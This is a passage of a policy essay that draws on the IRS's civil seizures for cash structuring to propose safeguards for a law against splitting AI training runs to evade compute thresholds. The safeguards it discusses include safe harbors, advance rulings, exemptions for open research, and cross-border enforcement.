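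Some owners in the 252 cases that TIGTA called "legal source" may have been hiding income from the tax authorities, since the label meant only that there was no evidence the money came from crime. In 39 of the 229 interviews the auditors could read, the owner admitted wanting to keep transactions from the government, including one who "wanted to stay off the IRS's radar". The auditors found evidence that the IRS followed up with a civil tax examination in only five of the 301 cases. The share of owners with something else to hide is therefore probably higher than the 17 percent (47 of 278) that the government established, though nobody knows by how much.

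The auditors also obtained warrant applications or similar documents for 235 investigations. Of these, 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 203 listed transactions on consecutive days. The honest shopkeeper in the earlier example would fit both descriptions. In 68 of the investigations, some transactions exceeded $10,000, which suggests the owner wasn't always worried about reports. The court that cleared Dewey Taylor of structuring treated his larger deposits as evidence in his favor.

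### Questions after the seizure

Only six of the 235 documents mentioned an interview with the owner before the seizure, so the judges who approved the warrants rarely knew what the owner would say about the deposits.

Of the 229 interviews, 210 took place after the seizure. In 110 interviews, agents told the owner about the seizure only at the end, and in 60 they didn't mention it at all. They advised five owners of rights such as the right to remain silent. An owner who thought the agents had come to ask a few questions about banking had little reason to be careful, even though the answers could give the government the proof of knowledge and purpose it still lacked.

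In 141 interviews, the owner admitted both knowing that cash transactions above $10,000 required some kind of form and deliberately staying below that amount. Many of these owners were probably guilty of structuring, but some, like the defendant in *Baydoun*, may not have known that the form went to the government. In the other 88 interviews, agents did not obtain both admissions.

Fifty-four owners gave explanations that TIGTA considered reasonable and that agents could often have checked. Some said that an insurance policy limited how much cash they could handle. For 43 of the 54, TIGTA found no evidence that the agents had considered the explanation.

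The IRS said it often seized money before interviewing its owners so that they couldn't move it. That is a good reason when the suspect is a drug trafficker with accounts abroad, but a weaker one when the suspect is a local shop owner, who would find it hard to disappear. The auditors thought judges should have had more information, given how few owners turned out to be involved in other crimes, but they didn't propose that agents always conduct interviews first.

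### Four owners

One convenience store owner, who spoke limited English, said that IRS agents and local police came to his store, searched it with police dogs and blocked the entrance and exit. They told him that the IRS had seized his bank account and handed him a form consenting to the forfeiture. He said they spoke loudly and told him to sign. The IRS denied that anyone had been in custody. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) thought he had apparently signed under pressure. After the Institute for Justice took his case, the government returned all his money.

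Two men under the same IRS field office lost very different shares of the money they were said to have structured. The government accused an auto dealer of structuring about $359,000, which he denied, saying that his business routinely made deposits under $10,000. Agents seized about $262,000, and he gave up all of it in a settlement in which the prosecutor agreed not to charge him. A gun dealer had structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit, according to evidence in his case. Agents seized $500,000 and returned $450,000. The auto dealer thus lost 73 percent of the amount he had allegedly structured, and the gun dealer lost about 5 percent.

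In the 252 cases where the money came from legal sources, only one owner, a Michigan woman whose account held $59,675.03, pursued her case to a judgment. She won because the government had filed its complaint after a 90-day deadline, so the court did not have to decide whether she had structured anything. The court also awarded her attorneys' fees.

Almost everyone else settled or gave up. TIGTA concluded that in at least 37 cases the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of the settlement. The auditors couldn't tell whether prosecutors had raised the possibility of charges solely to win the civil case, which some states' ethics rules forbid. In nine of the sampled cases, prosecutors did charge people who ran legal businesses, including water parks and pharmacies, even though there was no evidence of any crime except structuring.

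The auditors concluded that outcomes depended less on the facts than on how much risk an owner would accept. An owner who had lost $74,000 had to weigh that sum against legal fees and the chance of a felony conviction, so even an innocent one might sensibly have settled.

### Why the pattern caught ordinary businesses

A series of deposits just under $10,000 suggests that someone may be avoiding a report, but reveals little about why. Agents who search for that pattern will find many cash businesses, because those businesses visit the bank often. These businesses are also easier targets than professional launderers, because they usually bank in their own names and keep money in the account, while a launderer can use other people's names and move the money quickly. "Quick hit" seizures probably made this bias worse, since they rewarded cases that agents could finish fast.

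As a result, a program meant to disrupt criminal enterprises took most of its money from people with no known connection to one. The transaction patterns it relied on were often a sign of structuring, as the 141 admissions suggest, but they were a poor way to find drug dealers and fraudsters.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it punished developers because their training runs stayed just below a threshold.

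### The reforms of 2014, 2015 and 2019

The IRS changed its policy in October 2014, the same month as the New York Times article. It would no longer seize money for structuring alone if the money had a legal source, unless there were "exceptional circumstances" and a senior official approved. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the next year. But the IRS hadn't defined "exceptional". Auditors reviewed all 28 investigations with structuring seizures in 2015, including criminal forfeitures. They thought the government had acted inconsistently with the policy in five and found no evidence that the IRS had followed it in three more. The IRS disputed the findings on those three.

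In March 2015 the Justice Department announced that it would focus on people who structure money to hide significant criminal activity. It still allowed cases that served other "compelling law enforcement interests".

Starting in June 2016, the IRS wrote to about 1,861 people whose money it had taken since October 2009 and invited them to petition for its return. It had received 454 petitions by the time it replied to TIGTA's audit. TIGTA wanted the IRS to return the money to the 231 owners in its sample without waiting for petitions, because people once threatened with prosecution might not want to contact the government again. The IRS kept the petition process.

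The IRS could reverse its own policy, so owners' advocates also wanted a law. Money Laundering News (2017) reports that a few days after the audit came out, members of both parties reintroduced the RESPECT Act, a bill to limit these seizures. Congress adopted its main provisions in the Taxpayer First Act of July 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or someone structured it to conceal another crime. The IRS must also try to notify owners within 30 days, and owners can ask for a prompt court hearing.

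The 2019 act restricts only the IRS, and it didn't change the crime. Prosecutors can still charge someone who structures lawful earnings.

### The government's defense

Richard Weber, then head of IRS Criminal Investigation, maintained that the program "never violated the structuring laws and related forfeiture provisions". Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* quotes his reply to the auditors, in which he pointed out that the law doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal money. TIGTA agreed that the statute allowed the seizures but objected to how the IRS had used it.

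The broader defense is that reports are useful only if the government punishes evasion. If customers could split their cash freely, banks would mostly report people who didn't mind being reported. Officials at most of the agencies GAO interviewed said criminals know about the reports and change their behavior to avoid them. Many said this makes criminals easier to catch in other ways, because splitting cash looks suspicious to banks. Agencies opened banks' reports of suspected structuring more than 450,000 times a year between 2019 and 2022.

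This is a good argument for having the offense and for investigating split deposits, but it doesn't justify seizing all the money in a shop's account before questioning the owner. Banks also kept filing many reports of suspected structuring after the reforms, so investigators didn't lose that source of leads. It is harder to tell whether more people now split their cash, because the number of reports also depends on how cautious banks are.

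### A threshold from 1972

Congress passed the reporting law in 1970 but left the threshold to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. A threshold with the same purchasing power would have been about $72,880 in 2023. As prices rise, more ordinary businesses handle sums near $10,000, and more of their deposits resemble structuring.

Some customers split their cash simply because they dislike giving personal information for the form. Bank employees told GAO that such customers may cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones, which can be a crime and which the bank must report as suspicious.

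Adjusting the reporting threshold for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut it by 65 percent in 2023, and an earlier GAO report gives the same percentage for 2018. The savings are uncertain because estimates of the cost per report differ. FinCEN's estimates imply about $3.40, or $71 million for the 20.9 million reports in 2023, while some banks' estimates range from $10 to $81.

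An estimated 76 percent of law enforcement agencies thought a higher threshold would hurt their work. Homeland Security investigators said raising the threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew what it was. Agencies open a modestly larger share of the biggest reports. In 2023 they opened 3.4 percent of those above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below.

Members of Congress have proposed a compromise threshold of $30,000. A House bill would set that amount and adjust it for inflation (Office of Rep. Barry Loudermilk, *Rep. Loudermilk Reintroduces Legislation to Modernize Financial Reporting and Protect Consumer Privacy*, 2025). A committee sent the bill to the full House in March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*. The Senate's STREAMLINE Act would use the same figure and raise the thresholds for suspicious activity reports, The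 Washington Times (2025) reports. In real terms, $30,000 would be worth about 40 percent of the original threshold.

The Treasury could act without Congress. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A long-established restaurant might then attract less attention than a new company making the same deposits.

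A fixed compute threshold also reaches more people over time because computing gets cheaper. At a quarter of the price estimated earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $35 million, which many more companies could afford.

Near the Mexican border, the Treasury has lowered the reporting threshold for some businesses that cash checks or transmit money. A 2025 order required them to report cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000, replacing an earlier order that started at $200, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the $1,000 requirement applies to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico. The ban on structuring also covers reports under such orders, so a customer there who splits $1,800 into two $900 payments to avoid a report commits the same crime.

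## Protecting legitimate distributed and staged training

The IRS seized money from ordinary shopkeepers because their bank deposits looked like structuring. An anti-structuring offense for AI training could catch honest developers in the same way. Many of them split training for engineering or commercial reasons, and their records may look much like those of a developer trying to avoid a license.

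### Why honest developers divide training

The largest developers have trouble finding enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the biggest training runs in 2025 needed well over 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 households use, and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay from Hyperdimensional, points out that a developer who can't get ten gigawatts at one site might get two gigawatts at each of five. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5.

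Hardware failures are another reason. If each chip breaks down once a year on average, the average time between failures somewhere in the cluster is

one year ÷ number of chips

In ordinary training all the chips work in step, so one failure can stop the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google paper, simulates dividing the chips into groups that keep working when another group fails. At the assumed failure rate, something fails about every 53 minutes with 10,000 chips and every three and a half minutes with 150,000. With 150,000 simulated chips, a single block did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for 16 separate groups. With 2.4 million, the figures were 40 and 86 percent. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the 11-percentage-point gain on 150,000 chips would be worth about $800,000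 a day.

Smaller companies tend to choose cloud providers by price. A start-up might begin training with free credits from one provider, then move its checkpoint to another that rents out spare chips cheaply.

Different stages of training also suit different teams and hardware. Pre-training usually needs thousands of closely connected chips for weeks. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of the time generating answers, which it can do on scattered hardware. A company may therefore give the two stages to separate teams at separate sites, or hire a contractor for the second.

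Developers try out ideas on small models before a large run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes progress in AI software as testing ideas to see which work, and each test requires compute. A developer that ran 200 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each would use a total of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without having split a training run.

Finally, some groups pool hardware because none of them has enough. Most universities have a few hundred AI chips at best, according to Hyperdimensional, and all their faculty share them. Other groups want to pool data. The owner of private conversations or car sensor records may refuse to hand them over but agree to train on them locally. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes split learning, in which participants with little computing power train only a model's first few layers and leave the rest to a server.

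### How low-communication training works

In ordinary training, chips exchange updates after every step, which requires a very fast network. In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps, then reports how much each weight has changed. The sites average these changes, apply the result to a shared model and repeat the process starting from that model.

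For a single weight θ and M sites, the calculation is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₘ)] ÷ M

new θ = θ − αΔ

where θ₁ to θₘ are the values the sites ended up with, and α sets how much of the average change the shared model takes on. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.44, 0.47 and 0.41. The changes are 0.06, 0.03 and 0.09, and their average is 0.06. If α is 1, the new shared value is 0.44. If α is 0.65, it is 0.461. Google's method, DiLoCo, replaces the second line with a rule that also carries some momentum over from earlier rounds.

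The sites may need to exchange very little data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a project whose participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges and compressed each update by a factor of more than 146. Together, these techniques cut traffic to about 1/4,400 of what exchanging full updates after every step would have required, and ordinary internet connections were enough.

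Distributing training across sites doesn't make the total compute harder to define. All the sites train one model, so a developer adds up their operations just as it would for chips in one building.

### Training over the internet

Companies rarely publish how much compute they use at each site, but volunteer and start-up projects often publish the size of the model and the amount of training text. Lidin and colleagues give these figures for their own model and two earlier ones. *Agora* (2026) gives them for Pluralis-8B, trained over 40 days on 330 contributing machines, most with consumer graphics chips. The last column estimates training compute using the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token.

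| Model | Who could take part | Weights | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Psyche Consilience | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with suitable hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | Anyone | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |

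Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model of similar size from 2023. This result is a clear advance on the earlier volunteer models. But Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach the EU threshold and 210 times as much to reach California's.

A lower threshold would affect these projects now. All four models are above 10²² FLOP, where the treaty from Scher and colleagues would require advance reports. It isn't obvious who would file them, since Covenant's participants could join and leave freely, and no participant in the Pluralis run ever held the complete weights. Kryś and colleagues call this kind of training "decentralised" when no central body coordinates it, though they knew of no project that had fully achieved that. For now, somebody still writes the training code, chooses the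 data and decides whose updates to accept. A law could give the reporting duty to those organizers and exempt people who only lend a computer.

### Using less, dividing openly and hiding the total

A statute shouldn't treat a developer that uses less compute, or one that divides its work openly, like a developer that hides a total above the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the differences look like this:

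| What the developer does | What it tells the regulator | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Trains one model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing, or the true total | Nothing |
| Trains one model at three sites, with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each | The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Apply the ordinary duties |
| Trains the same model at the same three sites | The sites are training three unrelated models | Apply the duties and investigate the false statement |

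The developer in the first row has complied, even if it chose 9 × 10²⁵ because of the threshold.

Developers in the second and third rows may have identical hardware, traffic and checkpoints. An investigator could not tell these developers apart using cloud records alone, but could easily do so by comparing the records with what each developer reported.

Some developers will disclose every run but deny that their compute should be added together. Three affiliates, for example, might describe their work accurately to the regulator and attach a lawyer's letter arguing that each company counts separately. They should be treated like a developer that divides its work openly, because the regulator has the facts it needs to reject the argument or take it to court.

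### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

A developer may also stay under the threshold because it doesn't need more compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post.

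A total below the threshold is therefore weak evidence of evasion. Suppose that one developer in 100 is hiding a split, that everyone hiding a split reports a total below the threshold, and that 80 percent of honest developers do too. Among developers who report a total below the threshold, the share hiding a split is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.8)

or about 1.2 percent. The regulator started at 1 percent and has learned almost nothing. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever most honest models fall below the threshold.

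Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. One commenter under backslashN's post had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a family of Claude models and lowered the estimate after the statement. A regulator that relied on such guesses could accuse an efficient developer of hiding two-thirds of its training.

Kaplan's statement also supports an objection to the whole offense. If companies can build leading models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, an anti-structuring law may enforce a threshold that powerful models can lawfully stay below. backslashN saw the news as a serious problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Algorithmic progress poses this problem for any fixed threshold, as Hyperdimensional had argued in 2024.

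The objection is right about the threshold, but a legislature that changes a threshold may still need to stop people from evading it. It can also add other tests. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a California legislative finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies.

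The strongest models may also still be above the threshold. The commenter on backslashN's post who lowered the estimate for Claude also notes that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's most powerful ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. The commenter guesses that the first version of Fable took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods could match it with 10²⁶. If that's roughly right, the threshold still applies to models of that strength but soon won't.

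Another option is to measure the finished model. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Dividing the training wouldn't help a developer evade such a limit, because the same weights have the same loss however many companies produced them. But pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, and Kaplan argues that developers could game the measure. A loss limit could therefore supplement a compute threshold, but it would be a poor replacement.

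All this supports punishing evasion only where lawmakers keep the threshold up to date. Prosecuting someone for avoiding a badly outdated threshold would be hard to justify, and the legislature should update it first.

### A safe harbor for declaring the whole program

The most useful protection would probably be a safe harbor for developers who declare a whole training program, meaning every run that contributes to one model. The declaration could be two pages long. It would name the participants, identify the checkpoint each run starts from, and estimate the compute for each run and in total. If the declaration was honest, prosecutors could not charge anyone in the program with structuring.

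Developers would gain certainty, because their lawyers would no longer have to guess how a jury might read an email about the threshold. The regulator would learn which runs belong together, which is hard to tell from outside the company.

The declaration would reveal commercial plans, so the regulator would have to keep it confidential, and a leak could still harm the company. The law could reduce this risk by requiring totals but not data center addresses. It could also accept declarations only for programs expected to exceed half the threshold. Otherwise the regulator would receive thousands of precautionary filings about small models.

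The main danger is that companies could use a declaration to avoid a license. Suppose a licensing law counts only each company's own compute. Three affiliates could declare their runs of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, receive immunity and release the model without a license. The safe harbor should therefore apply only if the participants accept the combined total. They would be safe from a structuring charge but would still need the license. This fits the civil rule from the drafting discussion, which treats the participants as one developer.

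A developer might also wait to declare its runs until an investigator contacted it. To prevent this, the safe harbor could require developers to declare runs before their combined compute passes the threshold, and in any case before an inquiry begins. A developer that knowingly left out a run would lose its protection, but one that forgot a minor run should be able to add it.

Declarations must also allow for changes of plan. Lidin and colleagues explain that Covenant's organizers extended their training schedule partway through because they had fewer participants than the original schedule needed. A developer shouldn't need permission for a change like that. It could instead update its declaration if the expected total compute rose by more than, say, 30 percent or crossed a threshold.

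### Advance rulings

A safe harbor doesn't help a developer that can't tell whether two runs belong to one program. Distillation, merged models and partly owned affiliates all raise this question. An advance ruling would let the developer describe its plan and get a binding answer before paying for the training. Similarly, in merger law, 16 CFR 803.30 lets companies ask federal antitrust staff whether they must notify the government of a deal.

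At the earlier estimate of $140 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, the 1.2 × 10²⁶ model would cost about $170 million, so it would be worth waiting a few weeks for an answer. Six months would be too long, since the run itself might take less time. The law could give the regulator 30 days to answer. If the regulator missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead without risking prosecution, but the regulator could still decide later that the runs counted together.

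Rulings are open to abuse because a company can describe its plan selectively. It might mention that an affiliate will do the second run but not that the affiliate has no staff. A ruling should protect a developer only if its description was accurate and complete. A company might also submit ten versions of a plan to find out exactly what the rules allow. That seems tolerable, and even useful if the regulator publishes its answers without company names, because other developers can then learn from them.

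The regulator would need staff who understand training well enough to issue rulings. Without them, it would rule slowly or say only that everything depends on the facts, which is roughly what FinCEN told banks about businesses with a common owner.

### Correcting an honest estimate

Developers have to estimate compute before training, and they sometimes get it wrong. A company might plan a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, extend it because the model is still improving, and discover from its logs that it used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody should face a criminal charge for an unplanned overrun like this.

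California's vetoed SB 1047 included some of this tolerance. ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that one of the bill's tests depended on the cost of training "as reasonably assessed by the developer". A structuring law could apply similar wording to compute and give the developer 30 days to correct an estimate after learning it was wrong. The developer would then owe the same documents as any other developer above the threshold.

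This does the government little harm except delay, although a month matters if the model is already in use. The risk is that developers will underestimate on purpose and correct the figure only if someone asks. It would help to require developers to write down their calculations before the run and make any correction before an inquiry begins. Repeated errors would also count against a developer, since a company that underestimates five runs in a row by 25 percent either has a bad method or is using the margin deliberately.

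### Exempt customers in banking

Cash reporting rules protect routine business by letting banks stop filing currency transaction reports on certain customers. Under 31 CFR 1020.315, government agencies, other banks and companies listed on the main US stock exchanges can qualify regardless of their transaction history. An ordinary US business can qualify after two months as a customer if it often makes cash transactions over $10,000, unless it mainly sells cars, runs casinos or lends as a pawnbroker.

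A shop with this exemption has no reason to split its deposits, and the government loses little because it learns almost nothing from a report that a supermarket deposited Monday's takings. The bank must still report suspicious activity, and it must review most exempt customers every year. The exemption doesn't cover cash that the customer handles for someone else, so a supermarket can't use it to deposit a drug dealer's money without a report.

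An AI law should not copy the exemption directly, because large listed companies are among the most likely to do training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the regulator wants reported. But it could spare known developers repeated questions. If a developer had a current declaration on file, cloud providers would not need to flag each job that belonged to it. As in banking, the arrangement would be reviewed by the regulator each year and would not cover jobs that the developer ran for others.

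Banks can exempt a listed company more easily than a new corner shop. An AI law with a similar rule would favor established laboratories. Basing the exemption on the declaration rather than on the company's size or age would avoid most of that bias.

### Open research and published weights

An exemption for open projects would be harder to abuse than one for all universities. A university exemption would be simple and popular, but a company could exploit it by paying a university laboratory to do part of its training. To qualify as open, a project would have to publish its participants' contributions, total compute and checkpoints as the work proceeded. Covenant's organizers have released intermediate and final checkpoints.

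A project that publishes its total training compute can hardly be hiding it, so exempting it from structuring charges would do little to weaken enforcement. The case for exempting it from a license requirement or ban is weaker. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the government has at least as much reason to review an open model before release as a closed one.

People who build on published weights also need protection, because a rule that counts the compute used across a model's full lineage would cover them. The exemption could apply to anyone who obtained the weights on the same terms as the public and did not agree with the earlier developer to divide the training. It would spare thousands of companies from investigating the history of every model they download.

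Companies could try to exploit the exemption by privately agreeing to train a model in stages, each publishing its weights for the next to build on. The exemption would not cover them, but investigators would have to find the agreement, for example by looking for payments or transfers of unpublished training data between the companies. Some companies would escape detection, but it seems reasonable to accept that in order to leave ordinary users alone, particularly because publishing the weights also gives them to competitors, which makes the scheme less attractive.

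### Requiring concealment

Legislators could also require prosecutors to prove concealment. The illustrative clause would then apply only to people who divided training to evade the threshold and also hid the connection between the runs. This would protect developers better than a purpose requirement alone, because a company can more easily control what it tells the regulator than what its employees write about the threshold.

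"Conceal" would need a definition. It should cover giving a cloud provider a false name, lying about where a checkpoint came from, and leaving a known run out of a required report. It should not cover using a project code name or keeping a model secret from the press and competitors.

A concealment requirement works only alongside a duty to disclose. Three companies might split a model's training to avoid a license, telling no lies but never mentioning it to the government. If no law required them to disclose the arrangement, a court could find that they had concealed nothing. The law could therefore require participants to file a declaration if they know that their combined training will exceed the threshold, so that staying silent would count as concealment.

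Companies might also bury the fact in a thousand-page filing. A standard one-line question about the combined total would deal with that.

### Limits on prosecutors and investigators

Federal prosecutors need approval from the Justice Department in Washington before they bring racketeering charges. A structuring law could require the same for AI cases. Few local prosecutors will have seen a training log, and a central office could compare a new case with earlier ones. It could also ask whether a letter from the regulator would be enough, without criminal charges.

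Approval takes time, and it concentrates power in a few officials who could spare a favored company or pursue a critic. The IRS's 2014 policy shows another weakness, since it let a senior official approve seizures in undefined "exceptional circumstances." An AI law should require the official to find a combined total clearly above the threshold, specific evidence of purpose, and a false or missing disclosure before approving a charge. The official should give written reasons that a judge or an auditor can check later.

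The law should also forbid the government from seizing chips, weights or money based only on a pattern of compute use. At $2 per chip-hour, stopping 10,000 chips for ten days would waste $4.8 million in rent and delay the developer's work. An order to preserve records costs almost nothing by comparison and would usually be enough.

In a few cases, an unlicensed model might be dangerous, and its developer could copy the weights while investigators were still asking questions. The law could let a judge order a short pause on evidence of both a hidden compute total and an urgent risk, with a hearing within days. Officials will be tempted to call every case urgent, as the IRS did when it seized shopkeepers' bank accounts in case the owners moved the money. If the government had to pay for the lost chip time when it was wrong, officials would have a reason to be careful.

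### A university consortium

Eight universities train an open model together, each contributing 300 chips for six months. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, the consortium performs about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold but far below California's, and each university's share is only 1.9 × 10²⁴.

The universities have split the work because none of them has enough chips, and they have not hidden the total compute. They could name one member to declare the program and publish the running total. The others should be able to rely on that member's figure unless they know it is false. The EU's AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, but the consortium would be unwise to count on this exclusion if it plans to release the model publicly.

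If a company pays for most of the work, supplies the starting checkpoint in private and takes the weights at the end, however, it should have to include the universities' training in its own compute total. The academics would be liable only if they knew that the company was using them to avoid a requirement.

### A start-up that changes cloud providers

A start-up trains its model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at one cloud provider, which charges $2 per chip-hour. It then moves its checkpoint to a second provider, which charges $1.60, and does another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP there, saving about $19 million.

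The move makes no difference in California, because the same company did all the training. Its total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it is a frontier developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers, so the providers have no duties under either law.

If a future law required cloud providers to report customers who exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, neither provider would see enough compute to file a report. The start-up could solve this by telling the second provider that the checkpoint has already used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. That disclosure should be enough for the safe harbor. The $19 million saving explains why the start-up switched providers, but it would not explain a false denial if the second provider asked about earlier training.

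### A firm that fine-tunes an open model

A company publishes a model that it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A medical software firm downloads it and fine-tunes it on clinical notes with 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $1.4 million. The model was already over the threshold when the firm downloaded it, and the fine-tuning increased its total training compute by half a percent.

The firm should be able to rely on the exemption for unconnected users without filing anything, as long as it keeps a record of where and when it downloaded the weights. SB 1047 would not have covered the firm's model either, because it covered a fine-tuned model only if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. The firm is still innocent if the original developer is later found to have hidden part of its own training.

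Its position would be different if it had received the weights privately before their release and agreed to finish the original developer's training. Even then, it could avoid a structuring charge by declaring the joint program.

### A laboratory with several sites

A large laboratory trains one model at three of its own data centers because no single site has enough power. Each site performs 8 × 10²⁵ operations, for a total of 2.4 × 10²⁶. A monitoring system might well flag the sites because each is just below the threshold and they constantly exchange data.

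If the laboratory has declared the program, an official can clear the flag by looking up the file. The laboratory must submit whatever documents the law requires for a model of that size, but nobody needs to ask why it used three sites. If a power shortage at one site forces it to move work to another, total compute stays the same, so the laboratory doesn't have to update the declaration.

Suppose the laboratory instead tells the regulator that the sites are training three separate products with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. The power shortage is still real, but it doesn't explain the false report. Investigators could then ask for the network logs. INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged updates every 38 minutes. If the three data centers did so at similarly regular intervals, it would be hard for the laboratory to claim that the projects were unrelated.

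## Splitting training across countries

The large laboratory in the last example trained one model at three of its own data centers. If those centers were in three countries, no single regulator could demand all the network logs, and each might find that the laboratory had broken no law in its territory.

Suppose a parent company in country A plans to train the earlier 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model and has subsidiaries in A, B and C each do a third of the computing. Country A requires a license above 10²⁶ FLOP and has adopted the illustrative clause against dividing a model's training. B has the same threshold but counts only a company's own compute, so the subsidiary's run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is lawful there. C has no threshold, so its regulator has nothing to enforce. Only A treats the arrangement as a crime, but two-thirds of the computing takes place outside A.

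Countries may also disagree about how much compute a training run used. AI chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with 8-bit numbers, which are faster but less precise. If one country counts every operation and another counts two 8-bit operations as one, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ 8-bit operations is over a 10²⁶ threshold in the first country and under it in the second.

Country A may be unable to try the managers who planned the split if they live in country B. Extradition treaties generally require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Courts compare the conduct, not the name of the offense, so B's fraud law might be enough if the managers lied to a cloud provider, but not if nobody lied about the split. Some countries, including China, also refuse to extradite their own citizens, and the United States and China have no extradition treaty.

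Regulating the sale of models avoids part of the problem. The EU's AI Act covers providers that put a model on the EU market regardless of where it was trained, so moving a run abroad doesn't keep its compute from being counted. But *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) cites an argument that companies are likely to exploit the Act's geographic scope to serve EU customers while avoiding its requirements. A rule about sales also doesn't cover a developer that keeps its model in-house in another country.

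### One limit for every country

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, drafted a treaty that would set the same limits for every member. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance reports of training above 10²² FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would also have to approve each reported run in writing.

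A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Many of those models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and their weights are public. Governments can't recall these models but could stop developers from improving them much.

The treaty also settles the dispute about 8-bit arithmetic. Developers must count either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

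A government can't measure the total computation used in a training run from outside the building, but it can look for chips. The treaty therefore requires members to move every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days, and to update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

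The cluster rule supports the training limits by making secret training runs slow. Scher and colleagues calculate how long the largest unmonitored cluster would take to reach the 10²² and 10²⁴ limits. The middle row uses the same calculation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What the treaty requires above this amount | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
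| 10²³ | No post-training | About 73 days |
| 10²⁴ | No training | About 2 years |

Two years is long enough to discourage most people, but 73 days isn't, so the cluster rule does much less for the post-training limit.

Passing a checkpoint from one small cluster to another, in the same country or abroad, doesn't make training faster. If three clusters take turns, they still need two years in total to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Clusters that train at the same time are a greater threat. Ten of them would need about 73 days if they lost no speed by working together.

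### Splitting chips and splitting runs

The treaty deals with splitting mainly through its rules on chips. Members may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade registration. Small sets of chips may stay outside the monitored facilities only if nobody networks them into a larger cluster or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. Chips count as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", so the ten small clusters would be a single unregistered cluster even if they were in ten countries. But each member registers the clusters within its own jurisdiction, and the treaty doesn't specify who must register a cluster that crosses borders.

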